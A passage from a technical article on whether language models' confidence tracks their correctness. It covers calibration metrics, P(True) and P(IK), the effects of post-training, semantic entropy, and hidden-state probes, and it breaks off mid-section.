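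With more than two options, changing the temperature can slightly shift the order of the confidences. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four categories. The probabilities are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 for one image and 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 for another, so the network is more confident about the first. At a temperature of 0.3, its confidence rises to 0.77 for the second image but only to 0.59 for the first, where the second most likely category also gains.

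In practice this effect is small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested image classifiers that could decline to answer when their confidence was low. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but hardly improved the choice of which images to decline. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped the most. Averaging can move a wrong answer below a right one in the confidence ranking, because it adds information the original confidence didn't contain.

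Temperature scaling would not have corrected the conjecture forecasts. If we treat each forecast as a choice between success and failure, a higher temperature moves it towards 0.5 but never past it. At an infinite temperature, every forecast would be 0.5 and the ECE would still be 0.397. These forecasts need a shift as well as a rescaling. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues also describe, provides the shift by adding a constant to the rescaled score.

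### Choices that change the result

Two studies of the same model can get different scores because they grouped the answers differently. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and 50% to the other half, and 70% of the answers in each half are correct, the ECE with two groups is 0.20. With a single group it is zero, because the average confidence is also 70%. Too many groups can make the ECE too high. If each answer has its own group, a forecaster who correctly says "50%" about coin tosses gets an ECE of 0.5, since every toss comes out as 0 or 1.

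Researchers have no standard number of groups. Guo and colleagues used fifteen of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of answers. Equal-width groups work poorly for confident models because most of the answers fall into the few highest-confidence groups, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that groups with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates, and that the best number of groups depended on the sample size. Some newer studies choose the number based on the data. For example, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises steadily with confidence.

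Grading can matter even more. In the conjecture study, the model gave two answers that were correct for the problem as written but not as intended. One problem allowed a parameter to be zero, which made its central equation true of everything, and the other left out a technical condition. Khaitan and colleagues counted both answers as failures, which gave an AUROC of 0.718 across the 92 conjectures. Counting both as successes lowered it to 0.660.

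Large studies usually grade answers automatically, and the grader's errors can be related to the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that answer length often links the two. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine". A grader that measures word overlap may mark this wrong because most of its words are not in the reference. The probability of the whole answer is also low because the answer is long. Low probability then appears to predict an error, although the answer is correct.

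Santilli and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty under seven grading methods and found that the ranking of the measures depended on the method. With graders based on word overlap or text similarity, answer length alone did about as well as established measures. When a language model did the grading, length came last. To check the graders, the researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. But if the same model both grades the answers and supplies the confidence, it may make the same errors in both, which would make the confidence look more reliable than it is.

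Grading errors that are unrelated to the confidence score tend to pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. Errors that depend on something like answer length are more harmful because they can make a poor confidence measure look like the best one.

The format of the questions also matters. With lettered options, each answer is a single token, so the probabilities of the letters are easy to compare. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated in this format. They would not expect the same calibration when the model can't see the options, because the probability is then spread over different wordings of the same answer.

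Choosing between options is also an easier task, because the model only has to weigh them against each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got clearly worse. To use that option correctly, a model has to judge whether each of the others is true, which is closer to what an open question requires. Good calibration on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on free answers. For long texts, it isn't clear what to measure. If a biography contains 18 true claims and 2 false ones, one confidence score and one verdict of right or wrong don't describe it well.

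A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 97% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02, but an AUROC of 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look good whenever accuracy is high. The same model would look badly overconfident on harder questions if it still gave every answer 97%. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE and AUROC together.

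Many papers don't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Liang and colleagues surveyed 146 papers that tested uncertainty measures against correctness, and 81 of them reported only ranking scores such as AUROC, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Developers often report neither ranking scores nor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of test results in each but no measure of calibration.

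## Do a model's output probabilities track whether it is right?

Language models learn to imitate text, which Karpathy argued is why they don't know what they don't know. Imitation also pushes a model to give each possible next token the probability with which it occurs in that context. These probabilities can be a good guide to whether an answer is right, though this depends on the form of the question and on how developers trained the model afterwards.

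### Why imitation can produce calibrated probabilities

During pre-training, the penalty for each token of text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This penalty, called the log loss, is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average penalty.

Suppose that in a certain kind of context the next token is A in a share q of cases and B in the rest. If the model gives A the probability p, its expected loss is

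L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p)

The slope is negative when p is below q, zero when p = q, and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A its true probability. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 at p = 0.7, 0.693 at 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9, and 1.389 at 0.99, where the model is almost certain of A even though A fails to occur three times in ten.

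*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the result for any number of outcomes. The expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data's probabilities and the model's and is zero only when the two are the same.

This describes an ideal model. A real one sees most sentences only once, so it has to estimate the frequencies from similar sentences, and its estimates may be poor. The argument also covers only which text is likely to come next, whether or not that text is true.

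### From a token to an answer

A model with perfect token probabilities could still give a correct answer a low probability, because it divides the probability among different wordings. For example, a model that is certain that fado is the national music of Portugal might give no single phrasing more than 0.4. Many researchers average over an answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length but doesn't correct for the spread over wordings.

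Conversely, some false answers are very probable text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4 had to choose the surname of a guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. It chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. "Presley" follows "Elvis" in most of what people write, so a model can predict text extremely well and still get this wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledge that their own work does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

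### The evidence from 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published the main evidence on this question in July 2022, ten months before Karpathy's talk. They tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters.

On questions with lettered options, which avoid the problem of phrasing, the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but it was no better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The poor results with "none of the above" were related to a bias against that option. Even the largest model used it too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help.

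For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge its own answers. They first sampled the model's answer to a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" In a second prompt, they repeated the question with the sampled answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "A".

They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short programs and passages with a missing last word. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was badly calibrated. Most values were near 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers scored above 50%. Adding twenty examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved the separation between right and wrong answers less.

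Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs. If the samples for the third US president are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, the disagreement suggests that any one of them could be wrong.

At every size, the models were better at telling which answers were right when the answers came from a smaller model than when they were their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own samples lie close to the boundary of what it would accept as true. Self-evaluation still improved with size. The larger the model, the more the accuracy of its answers with P(True) above 50% exceeded its overall accuracy.

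### Predicting success before answering

P(True) applies to an answer the model has already given. Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(IK), for "I know", which is the model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. This is closer to the ability in Karpathy's example, where the writer realises she doesn't remember the population of Alaska and then looks it up.

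They sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They then gave the model an extra output, a single number, and trained the whole model to predict the labels.

In one version, all the training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. In the other, they came from four of the five tasks below, all except GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the largest model usually got right from the rest:

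| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA (missing last word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very good at separating the arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but on LAMBADA it was only a little better than guessing. Arithmetic may be a favourable case, since the question itself shows that multiplying three-digit numbers is harder than adding single digits. Calibration transferred even less well than this ability to separate questions. On LAMBADA the model gave nearly every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

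P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had included none. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. For school mathematics problems, hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK) more than misleading hints did, and hints from other problems lowered it.

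A high P(IK) doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows something. For example, if the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, random guesses are right about three times in four. More seriously, P(IK) could measure only how hard a question is for anyone.

To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model gave somewhat higher scores to the questions only it got right than to those only the other got right. But the difference was only about 0.06, and none of the averages reached 0.5.

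They also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both models predicted A's results equally well (0.863). Much of what P(IK) measures therefore seems to be difficulty that the two models share. Detecting that a question is hard still counts as a useful internal signal, but it is less specific than detecting the model's own gaps.

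These results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of Karpathy's claim, that nothing a model computes differs between its right and wrong answers. They are compatible with the weak reading, because Kadavath and colleagues had to prompt the models for P(True) and train them to predict P(IK), and neither score affected the models' answers.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

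In March 2023, two months before Karpathy's talk, his employer, OpenAI, published results on GPT-4's calibration. It plotted the model's confidence in each lettered option against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" but found that post-training had made its calibration significantly worse.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the base and post-trained models did equally well on average, and the post-trained model did much better on TruthfulQA. A model can therefore become more truthful while its probabilities become a worse guide to whether it is right.

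Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage to the calibration of the assistant they tested, and largely repaired it with a temperature of 2.5. This suggests that post-training had mostly preserved the ranking of answers but made the probabilities too extreme. They warned that more intensive training with rewards might cause damage that no single temperature could fix.

The effect of rewards is easy to see in the earlier example with two outcomes. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 in 70% of cases, and answer B earns it in the other 30%. A model that answers A with probability p earns on average

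0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, but the average reward for correct answers is highest when the model always answers A, which means giving it a token probability of 1. Common training methods limit how far each update can move the model, but the updates still push the probability towards 1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to a related effect of training on human preferences, "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates its probability on a favoured answer over others that may also be correct.

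Xie and colleagues, at Amazon, compared three kinds of further training on Qwen3-4B, a small open assistant, using seven tests. On four, they took the model's confidence to be the probability of the label it chose. On the other three, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as in P(True) but without solved examples.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
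|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Further training on example answers | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Further training with rewards | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Further training on preferences | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Training on example answers, which uses log loss, clearly gave the best calibration. Xie and colleagues conclude that training with rewards and preferences makes confidence less reliable, but the table supports this only indirectly. ECE fell after all three kinds of training, and they attribute the drop for rewards and preferences to higher accuracy. The released model had already been trained with rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison how well calibrated it was before that. The further training also covered the same seven tasks the model was tested on, including the Yes/No questions, so the good result may not carry over to other subjects.

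Their retrieval experiment shows this miscalibration. The system looked up background text whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. The released model's confidence was below 0.1 for 25% of its answers, between 0.1 and 0.9 for about 6%, and above 0.9 for 69%, although it answered just 54% of the questions correctly. After the model was trained on example answers, its confidence was between 0.1 and 0.9 for about 82% of its answers.

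The size of this problem varies between assistants. In the same study, GLM-4-9B, another small open assistant, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four tests with labels, but between 0.137 and 0.315 when it judged its own answers. Newer models can also do much better than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

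Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to how someone words a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 2 base model with its chat version on paraphrased questions. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording. The base model was already well calibrated on each paraphrase, and pooling its answers over several paraphrases barely improved its calibration.

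Assistants may have a further difficulty with P(True), because the chat format marks who wrote what. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

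### Measuring the spread over meanings

P(True) requires asking the model a further question, and its calibration depends on examples. A simpler method is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and measured their spread using entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer. On trivia questions, entropy was lower when the model was right. But on programming problems, entropy became less useful as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

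Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, addresses this by ignoring differences in wording. It works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, makes this judgment.
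3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of the group with meaning c. If token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c) and works about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of three questions, all worded differently. The first question is about fado, and the other two rows are possible results for the cancer drug sotorasib, whose target is KRAS G12C. Using the shares of samples gives:

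| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mean "Portugal" | 2.30 | 0 |
| 6 mean "G12C", 4 mean "G12D" | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 10 mean "G12D" | 2.30 | 0 |

In the second row, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. Entropy over wordings is the same in all three rows. Semantic entropy is higher for the doubtful answer, but it is zero for both the sure, correct answer and the consistent error in the last row.

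Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open assistants from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across the 30 combinations, it averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which also measures differences in wording, scored 0.691, P(True) scored 0.698, and a probe trained on hidden states scored 0.687. Semantic entropy needs no training on questions with known answers, so it has an advantage over the probe when the questions differ from those the probe was trained on.

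Farquhar and colleagues took their results as evidence that models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. They added that the models "just don't know they know what they don't know". On this reading, a fairly reliable signal exists but the model does not report it, so an outside program has to collect the samples and compute the score.

The method therefore takes a lot of computation. For every question, the model has to generate ten extra answers, and the program has to compare each new answer with one from every existing group, in both directions. That means 18 comparisons if all ten answers mean the same thing and up to 90 if they all differ.

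Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgment. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had to split the text into single claims, write questions for each claim and sample new answers to the questions.

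The failure to detect consistent errors is more fundamental, because neither better grouping nor a larger sample can fix it. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

### Are base models calibrated over meanings?

Semantic entropy ranks answers, but its values are not probabilities of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether a model's probabilities over meanings are also calibrated. They sampled 50 answers per question and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence.

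They also explained why training on tokens could lead to this. Suppose that, for each question in some set, 70% of a base model's answers share the same meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of the most common meaning slightly less likely whenever that meaning's share is 70%. If each answer is treated as simply right or wrong, the expected loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Training tends to make improvements of this kind, so a well-trained base model should have few left to make.

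To make this correction, however, the model has to adjust its first token, before it has written any of the answer. It can do so only if its computation already reflects how likely it is to answer, say, "Paris" in any wording. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated over meanings when they can predict the distribution of their answers from the question alone. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if it has no such correction left to make. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture, including the assumption that training finds every correction that is easy to learn.

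The experiments support it well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650, testing models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on trivia, other factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a full sentence. The smallest models were about as well calibrated as the largest, so a model can be calibrated even if it knows little.

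When the base models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident on mathematics. This fits the explanation, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. For example, if 60% of samples give the correct answer and the rest give various wrong ones, the confidence is only 60% even though the most common answer is right.

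To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. This training doesn't require the right answers. Models whose add-ons predicted this well also tended to be well calibrated.

Many of the post-trained models, by contrast, were overconfident. Calibration can worsen during preference training. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional training on preferences was much worse. This comparison is cleaner than the one by Xie and colleagues because it starts from a base model.

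Karpathy said models don't know what they don't know because they imitate text, but in these results the models that only imitate text have the better calibrated probabilities. Their calibration still depends on the training text. If most writers share a misconception, the argument from log loss gives no reason to expect a model to assign it a low probability.

### Entropy in recent assistants

Option probabilities remain informative in at least some large assistants. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 exam questions with ten options each. The most likely option had an average probability of 0.554 when the model was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. The entropy over the options (maximum 2.30) averaged 0.845 for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones.

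With 61% accuracy, these averages imply a mean confidence of about 43%, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was underconfident on this test, unlike most of the assistants described above.

Sun then had the model try again whenever its entropy was high or its top probability was low. The model retried 61% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%, compared with 84.4% when it retried every question. Retrying a random 61% should have raised accuracy to only about 75%, so the probabilities did identify where a second attempt was worthwhile. Here too, an outside program used the probabilities to decide when to retry.

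Semantic entropy, however, can fail almost completely after post-training. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on assistants, because the assistants repeated their errors. When they were nearly certain of a wrong answer, ten new samples gave the same made-up name in 68.4% of cases.

This is far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found. They also tested assistants, but their models were older and their questions were different. In *The Alignment Paradox*, confident errors were concentrated among obscure subjects. Its repetition test also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes identical answers more likely. An AUROC for semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence about other models and questions.

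Other work confirms that assistants repeat some of their errors, but the share varies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of all its hallucinations on one set of questions. The 68.4% figure covers only errors with near-certain confidence. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that semantic entropy can catch more errors.

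Larger assistants may be harder to check in this way. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had base models and assistants write stories, and measured how much the stories differed in meaning. The assistants' stories varied much less than the base models' stories, and generally varied less as the assistants got larger. This is only indirect evidence about factual questions, because stories have no right answer.

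TruthfulQA is a hard case for semantic entropy because its questions target errors that many people make. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy on this test averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to be of much use, with an AUROC of 0.58.

In some of these cases, the hidden states still indicate uncertainty. Liang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result. The semantic entropy was therefore low, but the model's hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

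## Can correctness be read from a model's hidden states?

To find out whether hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, researchers train a probe on examples, usually in four steps:

1. Have the model answer many questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. For every question, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer.
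3. Train a simple classifier to predict the marks from the hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on new questions.

### How a probe turns a hidden state into a score

Most probes are linear. The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(right) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

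Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that right answers get high probabilities and wrong answers low ones. If a weighted sum is enough to tell them apart, the hidden states already contain that information in an accessible form. A more powerful classifier might succeed by computing the answer's correctness itself.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They averaged the hidden states for right answers (μ₁) and for wrong answers (μ₀), and measured how far a new hidden state lies along the line between the two averages:

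w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 3) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 2) and m is (1, 2). A new hidden state of (2, 2) scores 2/2.83, or about 0.71, so it lies on the side of the right answers.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit many training labels by coincidence, so only its score on new questions counts. Even that score is easy to inflate by mistake. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper by the same author had inflated results because examples built from the same item were in both the training and test data.

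The choice of layer matters because the model builds up its answer gradually. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes did poorly on early layers and stopped improving around the middle. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way up in all eight models with at least a billion parameters.

The choice of token determines what the probe can detect. A probe on the last token of the answer can score two sampled answers to the same question differently, but the hidden state at the end of the question can't reflect which answer the model will sample.

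### From true statements to a model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on the hidden states of models that had just processed a true or false statement, and found that the probes predicted well whether the statement was true. Burns and colleagues (2022) had earlier looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, without using any labels. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, explain that this method relies on logical consistency between a statement and its negation, since the two can't both be true. Orgad and colleagues (2024) examined models' errors and found that information about truth was concentrated in particular tokens, and that hidden states could encode the right answer even when the model wrote a wrong one.

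*The Confidence Manifold* also uses supplied text. In eleven models, its probes separated right from wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. Each question had both right and wrong answers, so question difficulty can't explain this. But the models didn't write the answers, so the result doesn't show that hidden states would reveal the models' own mistakes.

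### Before the first word of the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the last token of trivia questions, before the model had written anything. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested the probes, unchanged, on other subjects, such as the birth years of notable people and which countries cities are in.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the question alone, as summarised by a separate OpenAI model. This classifier could learn which questions a given model tends to get wrong, but had no access to that model's hidden states. These are the AUROCs for three of the models:

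| Model and method | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, question text | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B, probe | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
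| Mistral 7B, question text | 0.846 | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.638 | 0.559 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. On cities and birth years, the probe did better for all six. The text classifier had apparently learned patterns specific to the trivia questions, while the probe had learned something that also applied to other facts. Neither could predict the models' success in school mathematics.

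Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained whole models to predict whether they knew an answer, and that training could have created the ability. A probe does not change the model, so the information it reads must already have been in the hidden states.

The few questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had very low probe scores. Wrong answers with high scores were often near misses. For example, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

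Probes can predict a model's success in mathematics if they are trained on mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on several models and compared them with two simple baselines, the length of the question and a classifier based on its words. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.67 for length and 0.68 for words. But the baselines sometimes did better, as with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, where length alone had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.68 for the probe.

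The probes got worse when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information had only become harder to extract. The rest may not exist yet when the probe is applied, because the success of a long calculation depends partly on steps the model has yet to take.

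### While the model reasons

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait", and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used words like "wait" to split the reasoning into chunks, each with an intermediate answer, and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each chunk. They tested six open models on three sets of math problems and one set of logic puzzles.

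The probe's AUROC on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, was above 0.9 for the largest DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen. For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, it was between 0.80 and 0.84 in mathematics and 0.67 in logic. The probe was also well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14. On one set of problems, a tenth of the way through a chunk, it could already predict with about 65% accuracy whether the next intermediate answer would be right, compared with 79% at the end of the chunk.

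An average score can hide large differences between kinds of error. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models. They restarted the model from many points in each solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some solutions the model could recover from every point they tried, while in others it could recover up to a certain step and almost never afterwards.

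Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 overall. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined received a probability of at least 50%, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable. A solution that goes wrong at one step and then continues smoothly may look much like a successful one. None of the individual probes they tested located the fatal step more accurately than a rule that always guessed a late step, using only the solution's length.

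### Length, wording and token probability

A probe might only be detecting something visible in the output. For example, long solutions are wrong more often, and hidden states contain information about length.

Subhnil and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The classifier scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, against 0.81 for the probe. They had decided beforehand to count a probe as using extra information only if it led by at least 0.05, and this one did not. However, adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction.

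Token probabilities can also predict correctness fairly well when researchers track them through the whole solution. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertainty rose and fell as five small models worked, mostly using token probabilities. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct solutions. A classifier using the shape of this curve had an AUROC of up to 0.807 on school mathematics, and 0.801 when it had only the first 300 tokens.

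Kirin combined hidden states with two simple measures, solution length and token probability. For solutions to school mathematics problems, the simple measures together gave an AUROC of 0.731, and hidden states alone gave 0.745. Combining all three gave 0.797, so the hidden states contained information that the simple measures missed.

A model may have an internal signal even when a classifier that uses only the text does as well as a probe. The model wrote the text, and if it backtracks more often when it is likely to be wrong, the signal has already affected its output. But the classifier's result does mean that a user might not need access to the hidden states to detect the signal.

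### Is it only the difficulty of the question?

Like P(IK), a probe might detect only how hard a question is for anyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on mathematics competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' performance. Probes predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. However, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted which problems that model would fail better than the human ratings did, so its hidden states reflect more than what students find hard.

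Questions that are hard for one model may be hard for all models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. They used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of similar size, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. If a model's hidden states contained information about its own success that other models' hidden states lacked, a probe trained on them should predict that success better than a probe trained on another model's hidden states.

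Across all the questions, a model's own hidden states mostly predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detected one model's success would usually be correct about the others. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage of about 5%, which grew in the later layers. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

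On these questions, any trace of the other model's own success would push the probe toward the wrong prediction, which could account for part of the gap. But that too would mean that hidden states contain information specific to one model. The advantage is small, which agrees with what Kadavath and colleagues found when they trained two models to predict each other's results. A probe mostly detects difficulty that models share, but on factual questions it also detects a little information specific to one model.

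### Two answers to the same question

Kirin controlled for difficulty more strictly by comparing different answers to the same question from the same model. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for each token. In each logic question, Kirin gave it some facts and rules and asked whether a further statement was true, false or unknown.

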